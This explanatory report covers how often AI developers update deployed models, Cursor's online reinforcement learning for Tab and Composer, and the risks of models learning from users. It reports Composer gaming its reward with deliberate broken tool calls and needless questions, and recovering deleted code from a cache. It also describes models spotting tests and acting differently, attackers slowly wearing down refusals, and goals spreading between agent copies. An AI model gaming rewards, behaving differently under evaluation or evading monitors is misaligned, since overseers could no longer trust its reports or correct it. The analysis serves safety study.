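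At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Withholding a release is probably the least damaging way for a developer to correct a model, because the faulty version never makes decisions for customers. But it works only if tests find the fault, which OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had failed to do.

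None of these measures appears to have changed the weights of a model that customers were already using. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face two days after OpenAI put it on sale. OpenAI had switched off safeguards during the tests that are present in the customer version, and it argues that these safeguards make the product much safer. It found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the cybersecurity test "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

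That would be a large improvement without any retraining. But the figure comes from OpenAI and applies to a test in which the model is asked to find security weaknesses, so it may not apply to an agent that breaks into a website while looking up a statistic. The tendency also remains in the weights, and API customers who write their own prompts may lose much of the protection.

OpenAI plans to train later models on examples of unauthorised access and other harm to third parties, and to penalise such behaviour more consistently during reinforcement learning. It will also test the models it uses internally to teach other models, since a fault in an unreleased model could otherwise pass to a product. Customers would receive these corrections only with a new release.

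Discovery time therefore adds to the 30 to 97 days estimated earlier for OpenAI to correct a fault in one of its main releases. If finding the fault takes 54 days, as it did with the Medicare break-in, the total becomes 84 to 151 days. Anthropic released two successors to Opus 4.7 between the first breaches in April and its disclosure on 30 July. Neither could have been trained specifically against the fault, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

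## Cursor's models, retrained every few hours

Cursor sells an AI code editor and has retrained two of its own models on users' reactions several times a day. This is the closest published example of online training in a widely used language-model product. One model, Tab, suggests code while a programmer types. The other, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor described its method for Tab in September 2025 and for Composer in March 2026. Nearly all the figures come from the company, and no outsider seems to have checked how well the retraining works.

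### When Tab shows a suggestion

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the next change to the code, which may be the rest of a line or an edit somewhere else. If the prediction is likely enough to be right, the editor shows it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it.

Unwanted suggestions distract people, and sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, dealt with this in 2022. A second, much simpler model scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead decided to retrain Tab itself to stop producing unwanted suggestions.

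Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. Tab gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The average is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Showing nothing gives 0, so a model trained to maximise this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

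The 25% threshold follows from the size of the penalty relative to the reward, so nobody has to program it into the editor. A company that wanted a threshold of 40% could use 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Length presumably matters because a model could otherwise score well by offering only closing brackets, which people almost always accept.

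### Why each update needs fresh data

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning. The "policy" is the model, which draws its responses at random, and users' reactions supply the rewards. The formula for adjusting the weights is:

∇J(θ) = E[∇log π(a|s) · R(s, a)]

Here θ is the model's weights and J is the average reward. Given the code s, the model produces the response a with probability π(a|s) and receives the reward R. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely, and E is an average over many requests. With the simplified rewards, an accepted suggestion pushes the weights three times as hard as a rejected one, and in the opposite direction. A request where Tab showed nothing doesn't push them at all.

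Cursor has to average over responses from the model it is updating. Suppose Tab often suggests a line that prints a variable's value, and users usually reject it. After a few updates, Tab rarely makes this suggestion. If Cursor computed the next update from last week's records, most of the evidence would be about the old suggestion, and very little would be about what Tab now suggests instead. Cursor therefore has to deploy each new checkpoint to users before it can compute the next update.

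Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, and Jain thought this could be much faster. Tab's small size probably helps. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says Tab is "a very small model" because its suggestions have to appear almost instantly.

The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, as seems likely, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 25, but rejections would fall from 75 to about 54. The main benefit was fewer interruptions, which was the purpose of the reward.

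### Requests between two steps

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 million every 1.5 hours and 33 million every 2 hours. The imaginary retailer that retrained its refund system after 30 days had a k of 30 million, and Tab handled that many requests in less than two hours. If Cursor had replaced Tab only every 67 days, as OpenAI did with its top model, k would have been about 27 billion.

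Most of these requests probably had no visible effect, because Tab often shows nothing and Jain counts requests rather than suggestions shown. If Tab displayed a suggestion for one request in ten, users would have seen about 3 million suggestions between steps.

A single step also makes only a small change to the weights. Cursor didn't publish how many steps it took to produce the new version of Tab. If removing an unwanted behavior took 50 steps, it would take three or four days and between 1.2 and 1.7 billion requests. The delay k measures how soon new evidence can begin to change the model, but the full change may take much longer.

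Even so, Tab nearly meets Christiano's low-stakes condition, mainly because ρ is so small. A suggestion doesn't change the code until the programmer accepts it, and rejecting one takes perhaps a second. If 33 million requests had all produced useless suggestions, programmers would have lost about 9,000 hours in total, and most would have switched Tab off long before then. Cursor's method also includes the occasional random choices that Christiano's definition requires.

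An accepted suggestion can do more damage. A programmer in a hurry might accept normal-looking code that contains a security hole. If this happened once in 100,000 requests, Tab would add 250 to 330 holes between retraining steps. Retraining wouldn't remove the fault, because the model received a positive reward when the programmer pressed Tab. Users depend on the checks that programmers already apply to code written by people, such as testing it and having a colleague read it, to catch this kind of error.

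### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer has more power than Tab because it can read and edit files, run commands and search the web in response to a request. Cursor does most of Composer's training before release, on simulated sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explains that the company starts with the open model Kimi K2.5, trains it further on code, and then applies reinforcement learning in environments that copy the real product as closely as possible.

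Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes work out that a simulated session is fake. It then tries tricks that earn a higher reward in the simulation, and behaves differently with real users. Cursor also finds it harder to simulate the person giving instructions than the computer that carries them out. These problems are an argument for training on real sessions as well, which *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 26 March 2026) describes.

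Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, then tests the new checkpoint. If the checkpoint isn't significantly worse than the last one, Cursor releases it to people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. The process takes about five hours, so users could receive four new checkpoints in a day.

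One of the tests is CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Like real requests, the task descriptions are short and vague. The median description is 390 characters, while the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Cursor also tests code quality, how well the model follows instructions, and whether it leaves files alone when the user has only asked a question. Automated tests like these fit within a five-hour cycle, but the slower parts of a frontier release, such as giving outside experts time to look for dangerous abilities, wouldn't. A company that wanted to copy Cursor's schedule would have to limit how far each checkpoint could drift between full reviews.

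Moving the new weights to the servers is a fairly small obstacle because Cursor can send only the changes. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, but when Cursor trained Composer 2 on simulated tasks, the changes it sent to computers in the United States and Europe after each step compressed to a few gigabytes. The live cycle probably takes hours because Cursor has to gather enough reactions and test the result. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward from real users as noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

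Cursor compared the retrained model with the previous one in an A/B test on Composer 1.5. The last column of the table uses invented starting values to show how large the changes would be if Cursor's percentages are relative.

| Measure | Change | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% | From 800 in 1,000 to 818 |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | From 100 in 1,000 to 97 |
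| Response time | −10.3% | From 60 seconds to 54 |

These are modest improvements, although a company that could repeat them every few weeks would soon have a much better product. Cursor gave no sample size or margin of error. The measures are probably close to the signals it used as rewards, which was the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o. But whether programmers keep an edit is better evidence than a thumbs up, because they tend to delete code that doesn't work even if the agent was pleasant.

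### Broken tool calls and needless questions

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues report two cases that appeared while Cursor was training Composer on live traffic.

Composer sometimes issued an invalid tool call, such as one the editor couldn't carry out. Cursor originally left these attempts out of the training data. Composer then began issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

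Leaving an attempt out has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, and the arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes failed attempts less likely and so makes the alternatives more likely, including the broken call, which is never penalized. Cursor wanted Tab to do nothing when its chances were poor, but the same incentive taught Composer to avoid difficult work. Cursor describes the broken calls as deliberate, but training could have produced the habit without any intention. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

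The other case was harder to spot because a good agent does ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, and nothing in the reward ever made another question a worse choice than an edit. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward. Without the change, the share would have fallen steeply.

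Faster retraining would only have strengthened both habits, as with the refund shop's satisfaction scores. The corrections came from people who noticed that the scoring was wrong. Cursor hasn't published how long either habit lasted or how many checkpoints it affected, so the five-hour cycle doesn't show how long the corrections took. Cursor also credits monitoring, which suggests that its tests before each release missed the excessive questions.

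Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and complain when the agent is useless, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is convincing for faults that annoy people, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but much less so for faults that users like or never see, which are a general danger of learning from users.

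### Longer tasks and slower feedback

In March 2026, most of Composer's sessions were short, and it received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expected agents to take on longer jobs in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work instead of single edits.

If a programmer gives Composer a job in the evening and checks it 12 hours later, Cursor could have released two newer checkpoints by then, so the feedback would concern a model it had already replaced. The feedback would still need to go through the next training cycle, so a checkpoint that had learned from it would arrive about 17 hours after the job started. Releasing checkpoints more often wouldn't shorten the 12 hours, and it would make the data more out of date, which the policy gradient method needs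 to avoid.

Composer can run commands as well as propose code, so its worst decision is far more harmful than Tab's. Cursor hasn't published how many tool calls Composer makes in five hours. If it made a million, and 0.8% of them were irreversible as in Anthropic's sample, it would take 8,000 irreversible actions before the next checkpoint. The new checkpoint might be less likely to repeat a mistake, but it couldn't restore a deleted database. Composer, with its five-hour cycle, is therefore further from Christiano's condition than Tab is with its two-hour cycle, and most of the difference is in ρ.

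### What Cursor does now

It is unclear whether either cycle is still running. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about the next version of the agent, doesn't mention live training. It emphasises training on artificial tasks, 25 times as many as for Composer 2, which led to new forms of reward hacking. In one task, Composer had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a program. It found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. Cursor caught this with monitoring software too.

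*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents with 63 points, behind Claude Code running Opus 4.7 (67) and Codex running GPT-5.5 (65). This supports Cursor's claim to train good coding models, but it isn't evidence about live training, because the index tests the finished model and doesn't separate the effects of different training stages.

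SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Cursor (2026). On 30 November it renamed the editor Grok Build, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) reports that the new interface can manage tens or hundreds of agents at once, and that some can keep working after the user closes the laptop. Cursor expected feedback to become slower with this kind of use.

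Before the sale closed, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had trained a larger model together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor on how programmers work and interact with agents. The model therefore learned from deployment, but the announcement describes a conventional release with no live retraining cycle. It also says that the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. If Cursor made the same mistake with a model it was retraining every five hours, one of the tests it uses to decide whether to release a checkpoint would be less reliable.

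Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has a comparable cycle. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to score answers, and released a named model every few months. The three companies' release notes fit that description, but they record only what customers receive. A company could train an internal copy on personal chats every day and release the result only once a month. The copy would then learn from fresh evidence, but users would wait just as long for a correction.

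Cursor also had clearer feedback than a general chatbot gets. Users accept or reject Tab's suggestions within seconds, and Cursor can see whether Composer's edits stay in the codebase. If someone asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash, the company may never learn whether the answer was right. Even inside Grok Build, a programmer who chooses a model from Anthropic or Google gets whatever weights that company last released, however quickly SpaceX retrains its own models.

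## The risks of letting a deployed model learn from its users

A company that trains a model on its users' reactions gives those users some control over it. Most of Cursor's users wanted working code and pushed its models in a useful direction. Other users may be hostile or reward the wrong things, and frequent updates leave the company less time to notice the problem before the model changes for everyone.

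### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Within hours it was praising Hitler. Microsoft shut it down about 16 hours after launch, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute.

The evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned its abuse from users is weak, though people often cite Tay as proof that a chatbot that learns from the public will learn the worst of it. Microsoft encouraged the idea that Tay was learning. Fortune (2016) quotes the company's launch pitch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and a later statement that some replies were inappropriate "as it learns".

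Many of Tay's worst posts came from users who told it to "repeat after me", a command that made it repeat their own words (Walker, 2016). The blog post *Repeat After Me* credits Russell Thomas, a PhD student at George Mason University, with working out how much the command mattered. Users of the message board 4chan had been baiting Tay for almost six hours before one of them found it. Thomas first thought that Tay had learned the repeated phrases and was reusing them, but he withdrew the claim the same day because he could find no good evidence for it.

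The command doesn't explain everything Tay said. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up", according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Tay may have learned this from hostile users that day, or from the material Microsoft used to build it, which included anonymised public data. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published whether or how conversations changed the model. One of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed that Tay got better at speaking "to you" the more you talked to it, which might mean only that it stored information about each user.

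Tay is good evidence that people will organise to corrupt a public chatbot on its first day, but it is weak support for claims about online training. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom the AI Incident Database cites, argued that a bot that learns to speak on Twitter will learn abusive language, and that Microsoft should have planned for that. This criticism holds whether or not Tay was trained online.

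### Where a system stores what it learns

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three levels of continual learning by what changes after release.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | Nothing | Each request starts afresh |
| 1. In-context | The text of the current conversation | Until the session ends |
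| 2. Storage-based | Notes, files or other records outside the model | Across sessions |
| 3. Parameter-based | The model's weights, or other settings of the system | Across sessions |

They leave out new versions and one-off fine-tuning (extra training on a chosen set of examples), because a developer or customer has to decide on each. Cursor's models are a borderline case of level 3, because users' reactions change the weights every few hours, but Cursor runs the training and tests the result.

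In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as managing the model's context, the text it is given as input.

Changes at levels 2 and 3 can apply to one user or to everyone. If everyone shares the changes, one person's bad influence can reach all the others. Giving each user a separate copy contains the damage, but the company then has as many different systems to check as it has users.

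### Hostile users

If a deployed model trains on its conversations, a fraudster who tricks it repeatedly can change its behavior so that the trick is no longer needed, whereas a frozen model has to be tricked every time.

Suppose the shop with the refund system retrains every night on 10,000 conversations. A gang contributes 200 of them, all about broken zips, and marks every refund as a good outcome. Those 200 are only 2% of the data, so the shop's overall figures would hardly change. But if the shop has just 50 genuine conversations about zips, the gang supplies 80% of the data on zips.

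Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a slower version, in which an attacker gradually weakens a model's refusals by sending a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions. Their example is hypothetical, and the paper has no experiments of its own. But such attacks would probably be hard to catch. Today, someone fine-tuning a company's model usually uploads the whole dataset, which the company can scan at once. An attacker who teaches a model through conversation could supply the same examples one at a time, from many accounts.

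### Rewards for pleasing people

Honest users can also make a model worse. In 2025, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people. Composer learned to ask needless questions because its reward never penalised them.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), by Fazl Barez for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how training on user satisfaction could weaken a model's refusals. When an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, refuses a request, users sometimes object that they are security professionals who need to test a system, and most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot trains on user satisfaction, it learns to comply when users object this way.

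Suppose 95 professionals and five criminals object. If CodeBot gives in to all of them, all 100 are satisfied. The criminals' victims aren't in the conversation and can't press thumbs down, so the reward is the same for the five bad outcomes as for the 95 good ones.

Training on approval can also teach a model to mislead only the users who are easiest to mislead. Suppose customers give a financial chatbot a score of 0.5 when it warns them about a bad investment. One customer in 20 prefers false reassurance and scores it 1, while the other 19 see through it and score it −1. Reassuring everyone would earn an average of −0.9, so training would discourage it. But reassuring only the one customer and warning the rest would earn 0.525, slightly more than warning everyone. If the model could tell these customers apart, training would reward it for treating them differently, and the company's average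 satisfaction score would go up.

These numbers are invented, and a real model might never find so small an advantage among noisy scores, but the incentive is plausible. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 sequence "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", compares it to what happens at work, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time and salespeople often get better at manipulation. The post also cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to help a simulated student cheat on homework, as the student wanted, while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

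### Losing earlier safety training

A model's skills and its refusals are stored in the same weights, so if training on new tasks can make the model forget old skills, it can also make the model forget its safety training.

Fine-tuning a language model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safety training, according to a finding Stephanie Chan quotes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she gave at a conference in 2025 and again in early 2026. She also cites Jack Morris, who took gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had trained to behave as an assistant, and turned it into something like a base model by training it on a small collection of web text.

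Training can also have odd side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. They cite a more serious result from Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour made it misbehave in other contexts.

These are all cases of one-off training, so they are indirect evidence about a model that learns continuously from its users. Chan also thinks forgetting is less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more spare capacity and developers can mix earlier training data into each update. Including safety examples in every update seems a sensible precaution, but Chan describes the full reinforcement-learning stage as too expensive to repeat, and it is unclear how much of it a short refresher could replace.

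### Private data in the weights

People paste contracts, medical details and passwords into chatbots. A model trained on those conversations may memorise some of the text and reproduce it for someone else. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a memorised API key and a customer's billing record as examples of facts a learning system could hold. They treat such facts separately from a system's general abilities and tendencies, so a model could do well on tests of abilities and tendencies and still reveal a user's password.

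Developers who release a model every two months have time to strip personal details from the data. With a five-hour cycle, they have to rely almost entirely on automatic filters. Mistakes are also hard to undo. A company can delete a stored chat or document, but Barez writes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The surest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on the data and repeat every later update without it. A company that retrains every five hours and finds the leak after a month would have to repeat about 144 updates.

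This risk depends on how often a detail appears in the training data and how well the filters work. It is probably smaller for a model like Tab, which learns mainly from whether people accept its suggestions, than for a chatbot that trains on whole conversations.

### Tests of a model that no longer exists

Barez's main argument is that safety testing assumes a fixed model. A government institute's report on a model is useful because the developer then releases the same model the institute tested. If the model learns during deployment, users get later versions that the institute has never tested. CodeBot might learn about breaking into computers from security researchers who discuss the subject for legitimate reasons, and the report on its hacking ability would then be out of date.

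With Cursor's five-hour update cycle, a review that took a week would describe a checkpoint about 34 updates old by the time it was finished. Chan imagines a more extreme case in which each Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Testing updates to each user's own copy would be harder still. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that a full test after every step is infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each person.

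If results from more frequent testing influence training, the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. It may also learn to recognise formal, systematic questions as a test and behave more cautiously when it sees them.

The monitors that companies run alongside a model have a similar weakness. Companies set them up using the released model, so the monitors may raise false alarms or miss new kinds of misbehaviour once the model has changed.

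The order in which a system meets its tasks can also matter. *PATH-Bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents that learn from experience were given the same 50 tasks in two different orders, with three random seeds for each order. On a measure of how much earlier tasks helped with later ones, changing the order moved one agent from first place to third and another from fourth to second. This was a small preliminary study of performance, not safety. But if the order of 50 tasks can change which agent looks best, we may learn little from testing after one simulated history about an agent that has spent months with real customers.

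Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes over time by putting it through long simulated histories. Evaluators would pause its learning at intervals to test it, then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change. They acknowledge that this may fail if tiny differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour, much as tiny differences in the atmosphere today can lead to very different weather weeks later. They recommend starting with today's chatbots and agents to find out whether the method works.

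### Goals that change after release

The sequence on continual learning also describes three ways a system's goals might change during deployment.

- **Training the developer didn't choose.** Before release, a company can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. Afterwards, the tasks come from whatever job the customer gives the agent, and the agent becomes more like one that scores well at that job.
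- **Reflection.** An agent whose instructions conflict, for example because it can't be both helpful and harmless, may settle on a general principle that ranks one above the other. People do this when they move from everyday moral intuitions to a theory such as utilitarianism, and the theory sometimes recommends things that most people find appalling. A chatbot's conclusions used to vanish at the end of the conversation, but an agent with memory could keep them.
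- **Spread between copies.** If many copies of an agent share a memory or a stream of weight updates, a goal that arises in one can reach the rest. Goals that involve influencing future copies would tend to spread best.

The second of these is the most speculative, and the sequence acknowledges that other researchers disagree about it. One objection is that a capable agent could reflect on how to carry out a task without questioning whether the task is worth doing. The sequence replies that working out how to do something often involves deciding whether a smaller goal along the way is worthwhile, and that this habit may extend to larger goals.

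Their other main concern is what they call the loss of the last-mover advantage. Today the developer acts last, because nothing users do after release changes the weights. An agent that keeps learning can move away from the tested state. It can also learn dangerous information that its developer deliberately left out of the pre-training data.

The risks are much smaller if the developer limits how far the agent can drift and stores what it learns as readable text. For that reason, the writers think it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public, unless competition pushes them into it. If neither open-source competitors nor regulators push companies to do otherwise, the writers find it plausible, though they are unsure, that companies will keep such agents mostly for internal use. The public would then get frequent snapshots, each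 tested before release.

### Agents that learn through memory

An agent's behaviour can already change while its weights stay frozen, because its output also depends on the text it receives. At the end of a task, the agent or its software writes a note to a file. When a similar task comes up, the software finds the note and adds it to the prompt, so the model may act differently.

Suppose the refund agent handles a call from someone who claims to be a manager and says that the latest batch of coats has faulty zips. The agent saves this as a fact. Whenever a customer mentions a zip, it finds the note and gives a refund. If the company's other refund agents use the same store of notes, they immediately start doing the same. The model has not been retrained, and a safety test of it without the note would find nothing wrong.

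A bad note can also reinforce itself. If it leads the agent to pay 50 claims for broken zips, the agent's records will show 50 approved refunds, which look like further evidence that such claims are genuine.

Staff can read and delete a note in a model's memory, which is a large advantage over changes to the weights. But they have to find the note first, and copies may have spread. The sequence also discusses agents that copy the files defining their personality and use them to start new agents, which requires much less access than stealing a model's weights.

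In Christiano's terms, memory can reduce the delay k to almost nothing. A user who corrects an agent may see better behaviour on the next request. But the false report about zips takes effect just as quickly, and it reaches customers without the tests that a developer runs on new weights.

Today's systems don't learn very well from their users, which limits both the benefit and the danger. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) found that, on tasks such as exploring a database, leaving past work in the model's prompt beat methods designed for continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which gives agents a series of workplace assignments that build on one another, identified continual learning as a key challenge for current agent software. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a longer set of notes, or a better score on one task, doesn't show that an agent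 has learned anything lasting unless the improvement survives delays and distractions, carries over to new tasks, and changes when the facts change.

### The case for updating anyway

Freezing a model's weights also has risks, because the model repeats its mistakes until the next release and its weights don't change as the world does. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that systems trained by reinforcement learning should never stop adapting, because conditions keep changing after deployment and no agent is perfect when deployed. The sequence on continual learning also lists quicker correction as a possible benefit. If an agent misbehaves in an unforeseen situation, its developer could retrain it on that case instead of adding another line to the system prompt. It is uncertain, though, whether methods that teach new skills well will also teach good behaviour.

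One precaution is to make each update small so that no single one does much harm, but small changes add up. At Cursor's pace, a company would make about 320 updates in 67 days, the average time between releases of OpenAI's top models. Suppose each update made the model 1% more likely than its predecessor to comply with a dangerous request. No practical test would detect a difference that small, but after 320 updates the model would comply 24 times as often. A model that initially complied with one such request in 1,000 would then comply with about one in 41. Real drift would be less regular, and some updates would cancel others out.

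Cursor releases a Composer checkpoint if it isn't significantly worse than the last one, so small changes could accumulate over many releases. A company concerned about this drift should also compare each checkpoint with the version that passed the full safety review. Barez suggests a similar rule that would limit how far a model may move from its tested state and require a new review if it exceeds that limit.

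Another precaution is to test every update before anyone uses it, which *Physical AI* (2026) recommends for robots. The robot's software records successes, failures and moments when a person had to take over. Developers use these records to train a new version offline and release it only after it passes validation. This slows updates somewhat, but it produces a fixed version that someone can examine.

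The tests must use few enough resources to run often. Chan suggests checking rules that should hold whatever the model has learned. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. She doubts such checks would be enough. Barez hopes researchers will learn to check directly whether the parts of a network responsible for refusals are still intact after an update, but current methods for studying the inside of a network assume the network doesn't change.

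Fast reversal is probably the most useful precaution, since a company that saves every checkpoint can return to an earlier one within hours. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose automatic circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict where the learning is heading. Reversal works best against sudden faults. After a slow decline, the company may not know which checkpoint to return to, and it will lose the useful things the model has learned since that checkpoint.

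Together these precautions probably make frequent updates reasonable for a product like Tab, whose mistakes are small and visible. Frequent updates are much harder to justify for an agent that can move money or delete records, because its developer would have to use automatic tests to detect a rare and serious change in behaviour within hours.

### What rules for fixed models would miss

Wilf-Townsend identifies several assumptions in current regulation that would fail if models kept learning after release. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some of their rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of how capable a model is. A model that starts below the threshold might gain dangerous abilities through use, and an audit before release would miss them.

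Responsibility would also become harder to assign. In Barez's example, a developer takes care to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and may have had no way to detect it. The developer knows how to test for discrimination but no longer controls the model. He suggests requiring developers to log what a model learns from deployment, which would at least help investigators reconstruct what happened.

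Regulators could instead monitor models continuously. Wilf-Townsend warns that checking each user's copy could raise serious privacy concerns, since the copy would reflect what that person had told it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also describes monitoring after release as a possible answer, though much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

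Even rules that require a new test whenever a model's weights change don't cover changes in behavior caused by memory. The refund agent that started paying for every broken zip had the same weights as before, so its developer would have had nothing to report under those rules.

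## Pinned versions and the retirement of GPT-4o

Many businesses build software around one version of a model and want its behaviour to stay the same until they decide to change it. Developers therefore keep old versions running for months or years after better ones appear. When a new release corrects a fault, only the customers who move to that release get the correction.

### Why customers pin a version

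API customers choose a model by naming it in each request. Some names, such as "chatgpt-4o-latest", are aliases that point to a new version after each update. A name with a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", refers to a pinned snapshot, which is one checkpoint with frozen weights.

Suppose the shop with the refund system tests a snapshot on 2,000 old claims, and the snapshot decides 1,960 correctly. The shop's payment program requires amounts in the form "20.00". A newer version decides 1,990 correctly but writes "$20", which the payment program rejects. If the shop has pinned the old snapshot, its staff find the problem when they test the new version, before it stops any refunds.

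Pinning also protects customers from bad updates. The dated GPT-4o snapshots in OpenAI's API all come from 2024, so businesses that used them never received the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users.

But the shop also keeps the old snapshot's mistakes. The old snapshot gets 2% of claims wrong, while the new version would get 0.5% wrong. A large retailer making a million refund decisions a day would make 15,000 avoidable mistakes daily for as long as it stayed on the old version.

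### How long old versions stay in service

OpenAI says it gives customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Specialised variants, such as coding versions, get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*, which also gives each active model a date before which Anthropic doesn't expect to retire it, usually a year after release.

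Google has recently given much less notice. On 18 September 2026 it told customers that it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". According to Releasebot, it announced on 2 November, with 29 days' notice, that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to a newer model from 1 December. Customers of Gemini 4 Argon got 14 days' notice. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted only 56 days, although its introductory price was supposed to run until the end of the year.

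The notice period is only the last part of the time a version spends in service after its successor appears. The table shows the full overlap for some well-known versions, with end dates from the companies' schedules, including OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

| Version | Successor appears | Service ends | Overlap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 13 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 1,017 |
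| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 785 |
| GPT-5 | 13 November 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 393 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 February 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 351 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 June 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 February 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 286 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 36 |

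The longest-lived snapshot on OpenAI's list is the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, more than three years and four months after its release. OpenAI had said it might retire the March 2023 version as early as June 2024, but kept it for another 21 months. Anthropic's longest-lived dated snapshot is Claude Haiku 3, which it retired in April 2026, about two years and one month after the date in its name.

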